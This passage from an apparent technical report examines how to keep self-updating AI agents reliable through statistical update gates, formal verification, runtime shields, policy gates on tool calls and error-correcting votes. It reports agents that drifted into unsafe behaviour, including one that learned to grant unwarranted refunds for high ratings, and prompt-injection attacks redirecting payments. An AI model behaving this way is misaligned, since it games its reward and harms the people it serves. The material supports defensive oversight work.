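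The saving depends on hiding the claims and the exact scores from developers. If developers see either, they can make many more than 1,023 different updates, and the calculation no longer applies. Even a well-protected set becomes unreliable after enough use. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses that the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size.

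### Small permitted losses

An agent can deteriorate over a series of approved updates even if the gate makes no statistical errors. Many gates allow a small drop in accuracy, either because showing strict improvement takes too much data or because the update has other benefits, such as lower cost. Suppose the agency accepts any version at most one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor. Twelve updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass, and the deciding model's accuracy would fall from 95% to 84.2%. More test data would not help, because each loss is within the limit.

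Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for a diagnostic model with a tolerance of five points. Each proposed update was slightly worse at detecting illness and slightly better at recognising healthy patients, or the reverse. When the gate compared each update only with its predecessor, both success rates fell from roughly 79% to 72% after about nine approvals.

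Comparing every update with the original version prevents that decline but doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternately worsened and recovered. The gate with a fixed baseline approved nearly all the changes that stayed above the original level, and the model ended at about 75%, compared with 80% under stricter gates. To prevent such losses, Feng and colleagues compare each proposal with every version approved so far. The gate runs these comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure, so it can use the full error allowance for each comparison. In the first simulation, this kept both rates at about 78%.

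Even this gate can fail when conditions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such procedures control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which inferior updates looked better at certain times, the models the gate approved averaged 69% over the run, while a model that never changed averaged 71%.

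Feng and colleagues also found that no automatic gate could limit errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years. If the agency uses this review to test the current version on a fresh random sample of claims, the resulting bound holds regardless of how many updates came before or what mistakes the gate made.

### Gates for agents that modify themselves

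In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for learning systems. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a statistical alternative for reinforcement learning, called high-confidence policy improvement. It uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a new decision rule would perform, and adopts the rule only if a confidence bound on its performance is high enough.

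Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine applies an error budget, δ, to self-modification. If the tests are valid and their error probabilities add up to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement is at most δ. They tested this on a program that adjusted its own settings for a numerical calculation, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the only test was a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one useless or harmful change. With the full gate, which applies the error budget, none did. The gate needed almost nine times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. Testing each update at the 5% level, with no budget for the whole run, also let through no useless or harmful changes and needed slightly fewer evaluations.

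A strict budget also blocks good updates. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting one modest improvement with at most 512 observations. It was 28.7% at the 5% level, and 4.6% by the tenth test under a shrinking budget. If each test can use only limited evidence, a gate with a finite lifetime budget will eventually stop accepting updates.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) limit the share of bad updates among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting any at all. Their gate, TRUST, can become less strict after each acceptance. With a budget of 30% spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first update must pass at the 1% level. After one acceptance the level is 2%, and after four it is 5%. A language model can shift the budget towards promising updates, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is wrong.

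They compared five gates on question-answering and coding agents that revised their own harness. The results below are averages over three benchmarks and two current models, with five runs of each combination.

| Gate | What it limits | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score rises | Nothing | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | Error in each decision | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
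| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | Any error in the run | 0% | 2.8 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | Any error in the run | None accepted | 0 points |
| TRUST | Share of bad updates | 2.8% | 24.8 points |

The two strictest gates accepted three updates in total across all their runs, which is unsurprising with only 200 validation examples. If a 5% error budget is split evenly over 30 rounds, a Hoeffding test on 200 examples requires a measured gain of about 25 points. The simplest rule's final score was nearly as high as TRUST's, even though almost half the changes it accepted were useless. However, its agents' scores dropped further along the way. Their worst drop averaged five points, compared with less than 0.1 for TRUST.

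TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, it ensures only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lose ten points or more. A series of nine-point losses would not violate it. The gate also reuses validation examples and corrects for this by requiring more evidence from examples it has used before. The guarantee holds only if that correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right size from data.

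An overall score can also hide which tasks got worse. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, separate tasks that the current agent fails from tasks that it already does correctly. The deciding model fails on 5% of claims, so an update that fixes 40% of those failures adds two percentage points to its overall accuracy. If performance on the other 95% of claims changes by at most 1% on average, the loss is at most 0.95 points and the update is worth accepting. If it could change by 3%, the loss could reach 2.85 points and outweigh the gain.

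This test becomes harder to pass as the agent becomes more reliable, because fewer failures remain to fix. Cai and colleagues' basic rule cannot confirm any further improvement once the agent is right on about 97% of claims, given a permitted change of 1% and a total measurement error of two points. Measuring each update's actual losses, instead of assuming the permitted maximum, raises that limit. The agency must also make new lists of failed and successful claims after every accepted update, because the new version fails on different claims.

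*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a gate with limits on what the agent may change. The base model stays frozen, and the agent can modify only a small add-on and a versioned harness. On a small test of 52 software repair tasks, the system made small gains, solving 28 instead of 24 with one model and 34 instead of 29 with another. Wu and colleagues note that Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe, although its statistical components are well established.

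### Evidence from agents that changed themselves

A gate protects only what its test measures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* gives evidence that an agent can become less safe while improving at its task. An automatic search revised how a group of language model calls worked together on programming problems and kept the version with the best results. A gate that tested only programming ability would have approved this version, even though the share of harmful coding requests that the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new design, which looked harmless, produced three solutions and chose one. It tended to choose the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

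Memory had a similar effect. A coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and stored the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9%. In tests of agents that wrote their own tools, an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models ended with the agent using an unsafe tool or using a safe one unsafely.

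Safety declined gradually when models trained on their own data, but it could collapse suddenly when an agent relied on memory. In one experiment, a customer service agent behaved stably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe responses rose sharply. The experiment used a real model but simulated customers, and each check used only ten test requests, so it shows that a sudden collapse is possible but does not measure how often one happens. Other memory tests used 40 hand-written cases designed to lead the model into a bad shortcut, so their high failure rates do not estimate the rate in ordinary use either.

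*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) provides even weaker evidence, because its figures come from 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels. In the simulation, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% for stable systems but 50.6% for drifting ones. The limitations section contradicts the paper's account of its method by describing the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services. Rath also reports that long-term memory makes agents more stable, whereas the measured experiments found that memory made them less safe. The simulation shows what would follow from its assumptions about drift, but it cannot establish how real agents behave.

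The claims agent's memory changes with every closed case, so the agency has no obvious time to test it. The agency could create one by queuing new cases and adding them to the memory once a month. Each batch would be a separate update that the agency could test, reject or remove. This would also provide the versioned records that Nannini and colleagues consider necessary, but the agent would learn from new cases up to a month late.

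A random sample of claims might still miss the damage from a single bad precedent, because few claims would resemble it. The agency should therefore draw part of each test from claims for which the retriever returns one of the new cases, and weight the results by how often such claims occur in practice.

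## Formal proofs and runtime checks when the learned part changes

Tests, monitors and gates all work from samples, so each leaves some chance of error. A formal proof needs no sample, but a proof about a neural network covers only particular weights and no longer applies when they change. Engineers can instead prove properties of a fixed mechanism that surrounds the network.

### Proving a property of a neural network

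The property that researchers most often prove is local robustness, which means that no input within a set distance of a given one changes the output. If f(x) is the label a network gives to input x, x₀ is the given input and ε is the distance, the claim is that

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel.

Suppose the benefits agency has a tiny network that reads one number, x, and treats a claim as routine if its output y is positive. It has two neurons, a and b, each of which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise (a function called ReLU):

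a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = 1.5 − a − b.

At x = 0 the output is 1.5, so the claim is routine. To check whether it stays routine for every x from −1 to 1, a verifier can pass the whole interval through the network. Each neuron's value then lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower limit is negative, this calculation doesn't prove that the claim stays routine. The limit is too low because the calculation lets both neurons equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

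Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the error. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, a is between 0 and 1, and y is between 0.5 and 1.5. If x is at most 0, then a is 0, b is between 0 and 1, and y has the same range. The output is positive in both cases, so two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

Leading verifiers use sloping linear bounds, which are tighter than plain intervals. They split a case only when its bounds are too loose to settle it, a method called branch and bound. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases, so a verifier's speed depends heavily on which neurons it splits first.

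Such a proof does not depend on an operational profile, so it still holds if unusual claims become more common, as long as x stays between −1 and 1.

### What verifiers can handle

A yearly competition compares neural network verifiers on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. On the 3,373 problems of the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% within the time limits, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

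| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | The label stays the same throughout a box of sentence encodings |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of position and speed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimated remaining life changes in the right direction or stays in range |
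| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the pixels |

The 94% doesn't measure the share of useful properties that a verifier can settle, because the problems are selected. A problem set enters the main track only if at least half the competing teams vote for it, and its proposers often filter out problems that are too easy. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with LLMs, have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

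The sentence classifiers most resemble the claims agent. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and the verifier examines only the small network that takes the encoding as input. The box covers the encodings of a chosen set of paraphrases, so the encoding of a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

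Networks trained to be provably robust also lose accuracy. One of the competition's image classifiers was right on 83.5% of unaltered test images, and the verifier could prove that it would be right on 66.0% of the test images under any pixel changes of up to 2/255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Verifiers themselves have bugs. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which Claude Code wrote over two months, gave none, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Many verifiers also model the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold for the running system. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

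The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a CEN/CENELEC notice for its European adoption. Because the standard is a methodology, a provider that follows it must still decide which property matters and how large ε should be.

### Why the proofs do not reach large language models

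Local robustness is often the wrong property for text, because inserting "not" can reverse the right answer and two differently worded answers can both be right. It also often doesn't hold. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym changed the next token (a word or part of one) predicted by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 21% of the time, so no verifier can prove that those predictions are stable.

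The inputs are also hard to describe compactly. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that the number of token sequences grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A verifier cannot try them all, so it needs a simple mathematical description of the inputs it must cover, and nobody has one for every medical report a claimant might submit.

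Both problems get worse in larger networks. Each layer's bounds start from the loose bounds of the layer before, so the looseness that produced −0.5 in the two-neuron network accumulates. Ladner and Althoff could verify individual parts of GPT-2 and of models with one to two billion parameters, but their methods do not yet scale to a full model. They bounded the gap between a part of the model and a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it, so their results do not cover the model's answers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches a similar scale, with certified bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

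Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a model one block at a time and checking that each block's outputs stay within the range assumed for the next, which amounts to a contract between components. In one layer of GPT-2, the range they could handle was still only about a fifth of what was needed.

### What an update does to a proof

Suppose the agency retrains its two-neuron network and the output becomes y = 1.4 − 1.2a − b. The property still holds, but the old calculation no longer proves it. Reusing the old split, two calculations prove it again, giving a minimum of 0.2 when x is positive and 0.4 when x is negative. A verifier starting from scratch would first try the whole interval, get −0.8, and only then split. If retraining had produced y = 1.4 − 1.5a − b instead, the output at x = 1 would be −0.1 and the property would be false.

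Incremental verification applies this idea to larger networks. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues save the tree of splits from the first proof and start the next proof from its final cases. They also remove splits that did little to tighten the bounds. In their small worked example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound calculations, reusing the tree takes five, and reusing the shortened tree takes three. On real networks, their tool was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for collision avoidance.

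Later methods choose more carefully what to reuse. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a tool that first examines the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, this ordering helped mainly when the update had broken the property. When the property still held, the tool did about as well as that of Ugare and colleagues.

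Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, keep the smallest sets of conditions that made each case impossible and check whether they still conflict in the new network. After quantization, which stores weights less precisely, at least 90% of these sets remained valid in every proof, and verification was 14.1 times as fast on average. Pruning, which deletes connections, invalidated more of the sets. About one proof in six kept less than 20% of them, and three problems took much longer to verify than they would have from scratch, although verification was still 9.2 times as fast on average. These figures look better than Ugare and colleagues' partly because Li and Li compared against a slower basic solver.

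*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times, but these are for a series of questions about one unchanged network.

All these methods reduce the work of the next proof, but a new proof is still needed. They suit small networks and mild changes, and the verifier needs the weights from before and after the change. The agency has neither set of weights for a hosted LLM, so it can't use these methods when the supplier replaces the model.

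### Keeping a changing controller within limits

Control engineers addressed this problem long before LLMs. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets a system use an unverified controller by pairing it with a simpler, verified one that can bring the system to safety. A verified switching rule switches to the simpler controller before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover.

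For example, a delivery vehicle with a learned driver might be moving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The switching rule runs every 0.1 seconds. The vehicle can accelerate by at most 2 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s² or more. Before the next check, the learned driver could at worst cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes at most 10.2² / (2 × 5), or 10.40 metres. The rule therefore leaves the learned driver in control only if the obstacle is more than about 11.4 metres away.

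This calculation relies on the vehicle's physical limits and assumes nothing about how the learned driver chooses its actions, so it still holds if somebody retrains the driver or replaces it with one that acts at random. It does assume that the road isn't icy, the distance sensor is correct, and the driver can't bypass the switch, and it fails if any of these is false. These assumptions concern the vehicle and its surroundings, so they are the ones to check again when conditions change.

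Shielding applies the same principle to individual actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced it in a 2018 paper for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A designer writes a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. A program marks every state that breaks the rule, then keeps marking states from which no action is sure to avoid a marked state, until there are no more to add. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

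A shield can block an action well before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of battery per step and must never run out of battery away from its charger. If it has ten units left and is nine steps from the charger, the shield lets it step towards the charger but not away, because stepping away would leave it nine units for a ten-step trip.

After any change to the learned part, the properties that the fixed mechanism enforces by itself still hold, but anything that depends on the quality of the learned part's choices has to be measured again.

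| Property of the claims agent | Does it survive any change in the deciding model? |
|---|---|
| No payment exceeds the statutory maximum | Yes, if every payment passes through the check |
| No decision draws on a stored case that a caseworker has not confirmed | Yes, if fixed code removes such cases before the model sees any |
| Refusals are correct | No |
| About 86% of claims need no caseworker | No, because a worse model has more of its decisions blocked |

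A falling success rate can go unnoticed in such a system because the safety record stays perfect. If an update makes the deciding model propose unlawful sums on 20% of claims instead of 1%, the payment limit still holds, but twenty times as many claims stall. The agency therefore still needs statistical alarms, including one for how often the mechanism intervenes.

### NASA's adaptive aircraft

NASA has flown controllers that change themselves since the 1960s. One of its X-15 rocket planes had an adaptive system that increased the strength of its responses until it detected the start of an oscillation. In November 1967, the plane entered a spin at high altitude and later broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. An electrical disturbance and Adams's disorientation contributed to the accident, but the adaptive system's oscillation during the final dive prevented a recovery.

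In the 2000s NASA flew neural networks on a modified F-15 to see whether they could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The second version kept learning during flight, so ground tests could not cover the exact controller that would be in use. The engineers limited the network's influence on the controls, flew only in a restricted range of conditions, and kept the aircraft's conventional control system ready to take over.

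In 2007 Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, two NASA engineers, reported on flights that simulated a jammed tail surface. With the network learning, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but pilots tended to overcorrect in roll, which set up an oscillation. The limits and the fallback made it reasonable to try the network, but they didn't establish that it helped, so its performance still had to be measured.

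A real jam would also weaken the case for relying on the fallback, because evidence gathered on an intact aircraft would no longer fully apply. Simplex protects against changes in the learned part, but a change in the system being controlled can invalidate the fallback's verification.

### Rules for language-model agents

An LLM agent acts through tool calls, such as a command to cancel a booking or pay a claim. A gate between the model and its tools can check each call against written rules, much as a shield does.

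In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) use an LLM to turn a company's written policy into such rules once, in advance. The gate is ordinary code that relies only on facts from tool results and the user's messages, so the model cannot get a call approved by asserting something false. They test it on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

| Share of data-changing calls that broke the policy | Without the gate | With the gate |
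|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Airline, with a different model | 86.9% (359 of 413) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |

The airline figures depend on a strict reading of a rule about asking the customer for confirmation. On a looser reading, the rate without the gate was 36.8%. The agents also attempted far fewer changes with the gate. Even so, the first model's chance of completing an airline task on two, three or four tries in a row rose significantly. The remaining violations show that the compiled rules did not fully match the policy.

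Blocking a call can help an agent finish its task, because some mistakes can't be undone. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026), Yu and colleagues make this argument for tests that score only the final state of a database. They report that four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate on agents that handle bank accounts and read documents containing hidden instructions to redirect payments. The gate cut the share of successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, but success on tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, that drop could be due to chance. One payment the gate refused was legitimate. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill, but the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill, and the rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid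 before. In other domains, task success fell by as much as 76 percentage points, mostly where the agent had to act on something it had found by reading.

Rules that an LLM compiles from written instructions can be wrong. In one case, an LLM turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidate rules and 13% of the retail ones. Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules on records of successful tasks, and in a development domain they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to.

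*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) adds a proof before the agent acts. The model first writes a plan in a restricted programming language. A verifier then checks that every tool will receive valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, a plan to cancel a flight checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but not whether any of the flights has already taken place. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent acts on the booking.

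The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call. When the monitor blocks one, the agent can use the plan to find another way to proceed. On 207 tasks with four models, the agents never broke a written rule, while the best competing method complied at most 93% of the time. Their task completion rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative.

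Finding no violations in 207 tasks would by itself support only a violation rate below about 1.4%. The monitor gives a stronger reason to expect none, because it blocks any call that would break a rule, whichever model proposes it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives further evidence that such a guarantee holds when the model changes. Four models attempted violations that a gate could recognise from recorded data. These attempts occurred in 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on the model, and the gate stopped all of them.

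A gate that uses an LLM to make its decisions lacks this advantage. Yu and colleagues cite one such system, PolicyGuard, whose quality declined when its designers replaced the checking model.

### Errors that no rule can catch

The main objection to these gates, which the evidence supports, is that their rules cover only what somebody can write down and the gate can observe. The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* could not catch a permitted action that had the wrong details or was based on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent a payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. In another domain, one attack succeeded through the agent's written answer alone, so there was no tool call to block. The rules from He and colleagues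 likewise cover only what appears in the record of tool calls.

The claims agent's most important error is refusing a valid claim because its model misread a medical report, and it can do this while satisfying every rule about payments, records and deadlines.

The objection limits what a gate can guarantee, but the gate is still useful. The agency can use fixed rules for the failures they cover and have its caseworkers test for the rest. After the supplier replaces the model, the agency would have to measure again how often refusals are wrong, but it wouldn't have to recheck whether payments can exceed the maximum.

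The agency can also redesign the task so that more of it is observable. It could require the deciding model to submit, with every refusal, the legal provision and the page of evidence it relies on. Fixed code could then confirm that the provision is in force and that the page comes from the claimant's own file. These checks would block refusals based on outdated rules or another person's file, whichever model made them. A caseworker would still have to judge whether the page supports the refusal.

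## Long chains of steps and how errors are corrected

Fixed rules catch forbidden actions, but an agent can also make mistakes in permitted ones. Suppose a disputed claim takes the claims agent 100 steps, such as opening a file, copying a date or comparing two payments. An error in any step can make the decision wrong.

### Success over many steps

If every step must succeed, a chain of n steps is like n successive demands on a system. If each step succeeds with probability p, given that all earlier steps did, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step completes a 100-step chain only about 37% of the time.

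Solving pⁿ = s for n gives the longest task that the agent can complete with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, even though they look like slowing progress on short tests.

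In the formula, any error makes the whole task fail, but agents can repair some of their errors. If the claims agent notices and fixes 90% of its errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds half the time, the average accuracy is 99.4%. With that average, the formula predicts a 55% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 45%.

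Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of steps right on easy claims and 98.1% on hard ones, and half of all claims are easy. Its average accuracy is 99%, yet it completes 53% of 100-step claims instead of 37%, and 34% of 400-step claims instead of 2%. Nearly all the long claims that it completes are easy ones. (Handoffs between components can add further errors.)

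### When errors lead to more errors

Accuracy can also fall during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have done so 86% of the time.

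To find out why accuracy fell over long conversations, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

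Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that answer directly, removing the earlier turns from the input reduced the effect, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions if all are equally hard.

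In self-conditioning, each mistake left in the conversation makes another more likely. This matters for tasks in which the agent can repair its mistakes. It cannot lower the chance of an error-free run, because it begins only after the first error.

### Failure per hour of work

For most real work, nobody can count the steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a task by the time a person would need for it. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time, which statisticians call a constant hazard. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, its success rate on tasks of length t is

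S(t) = 0.5^(t/T).

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls T the 50% time horizon. It estimates T by fitting a curve to an agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Under a constant hazard, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails on about 2.5% of tasks that take a person one hour. Its horizon at success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), or about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

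The 80% horizons that METR has measured are somewhat shorter than a constant hazard predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with a prediction of 19. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from two critics of how people use METR's chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the 50% horizon at 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at four hours, compared with a prediction of just over five. In both cases the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, while a constant hazard predicts about a third. The second comparison is rough, because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it used then.

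Small differences between curves at an 80% success rate become large at 99%. The table compares three curves that all give a 50% horizon of 27 hours. METR fits log-logistic curves, and the one here has an 80% horizon exactly a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. The Weibull curve lets the hazard fall as tasks get longer. Its shape parameter of 0.6 is the low end of the range Fergus Hamilton estimated for leading models in January 2026.

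| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 23 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 6.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.4 minutes |

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. The time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to difficulty for tasks this short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks, found that difficulty for AI barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

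Results from real work depart further from a constant hazard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which would have lowered 46% to 21%. A mix of easy and hard tasks could explain the slower decline, and success did vary with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

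Such a mix also makes high success rates harder to reach. If the 46% applies to tasks of about three hours, a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. Naam estimates only 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and nine minutes at Google.

### Does the hazard change during a task?

In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this. The mix of easy and hard claims described above produces the same apparent decline, even though the chance of an error stays constant within each claim.

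METR's tasks differ in difficulty for AI, even when people need about the same time for them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run of about a third of the tasks and failed in every run of another third. If it had had a 50% chance of success in each run, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

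Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a task twice as long with the same hazard. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise. That result depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty. In the newer release, the evidence of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

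The constant-hazard model is therefore a fair rule of thumb for average success rates between about 50% and 80% on METR's tasks. It cannot support a guarantee at 99%, because the result at that level depends mostly on the choice of curve. It also gives little information about any single task, which the agent may always complete or never complete.

### Voting on each step

An agent can correct some errors by repeating a step and comparing the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that samples answers from one model until one answer leads every other by k votes. We can calculate how often this rule picks the right answer if we assume that each sample is independently right with probability p and take the worst case, in which all wrong samples agree.

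Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping all the right and wrong votes produces a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The mirror image is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original, whatever w is. The same ratio must then hold between all wrong outcomes and all right ones, so the rule picks the right answer with probability

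1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For n steps, this probability is raised to the power n. The table shows the results when each sample is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Average samples per step | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 36% |
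| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four takes only a third more samples. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains can be made reliable with surprisingly few extra samples per step.

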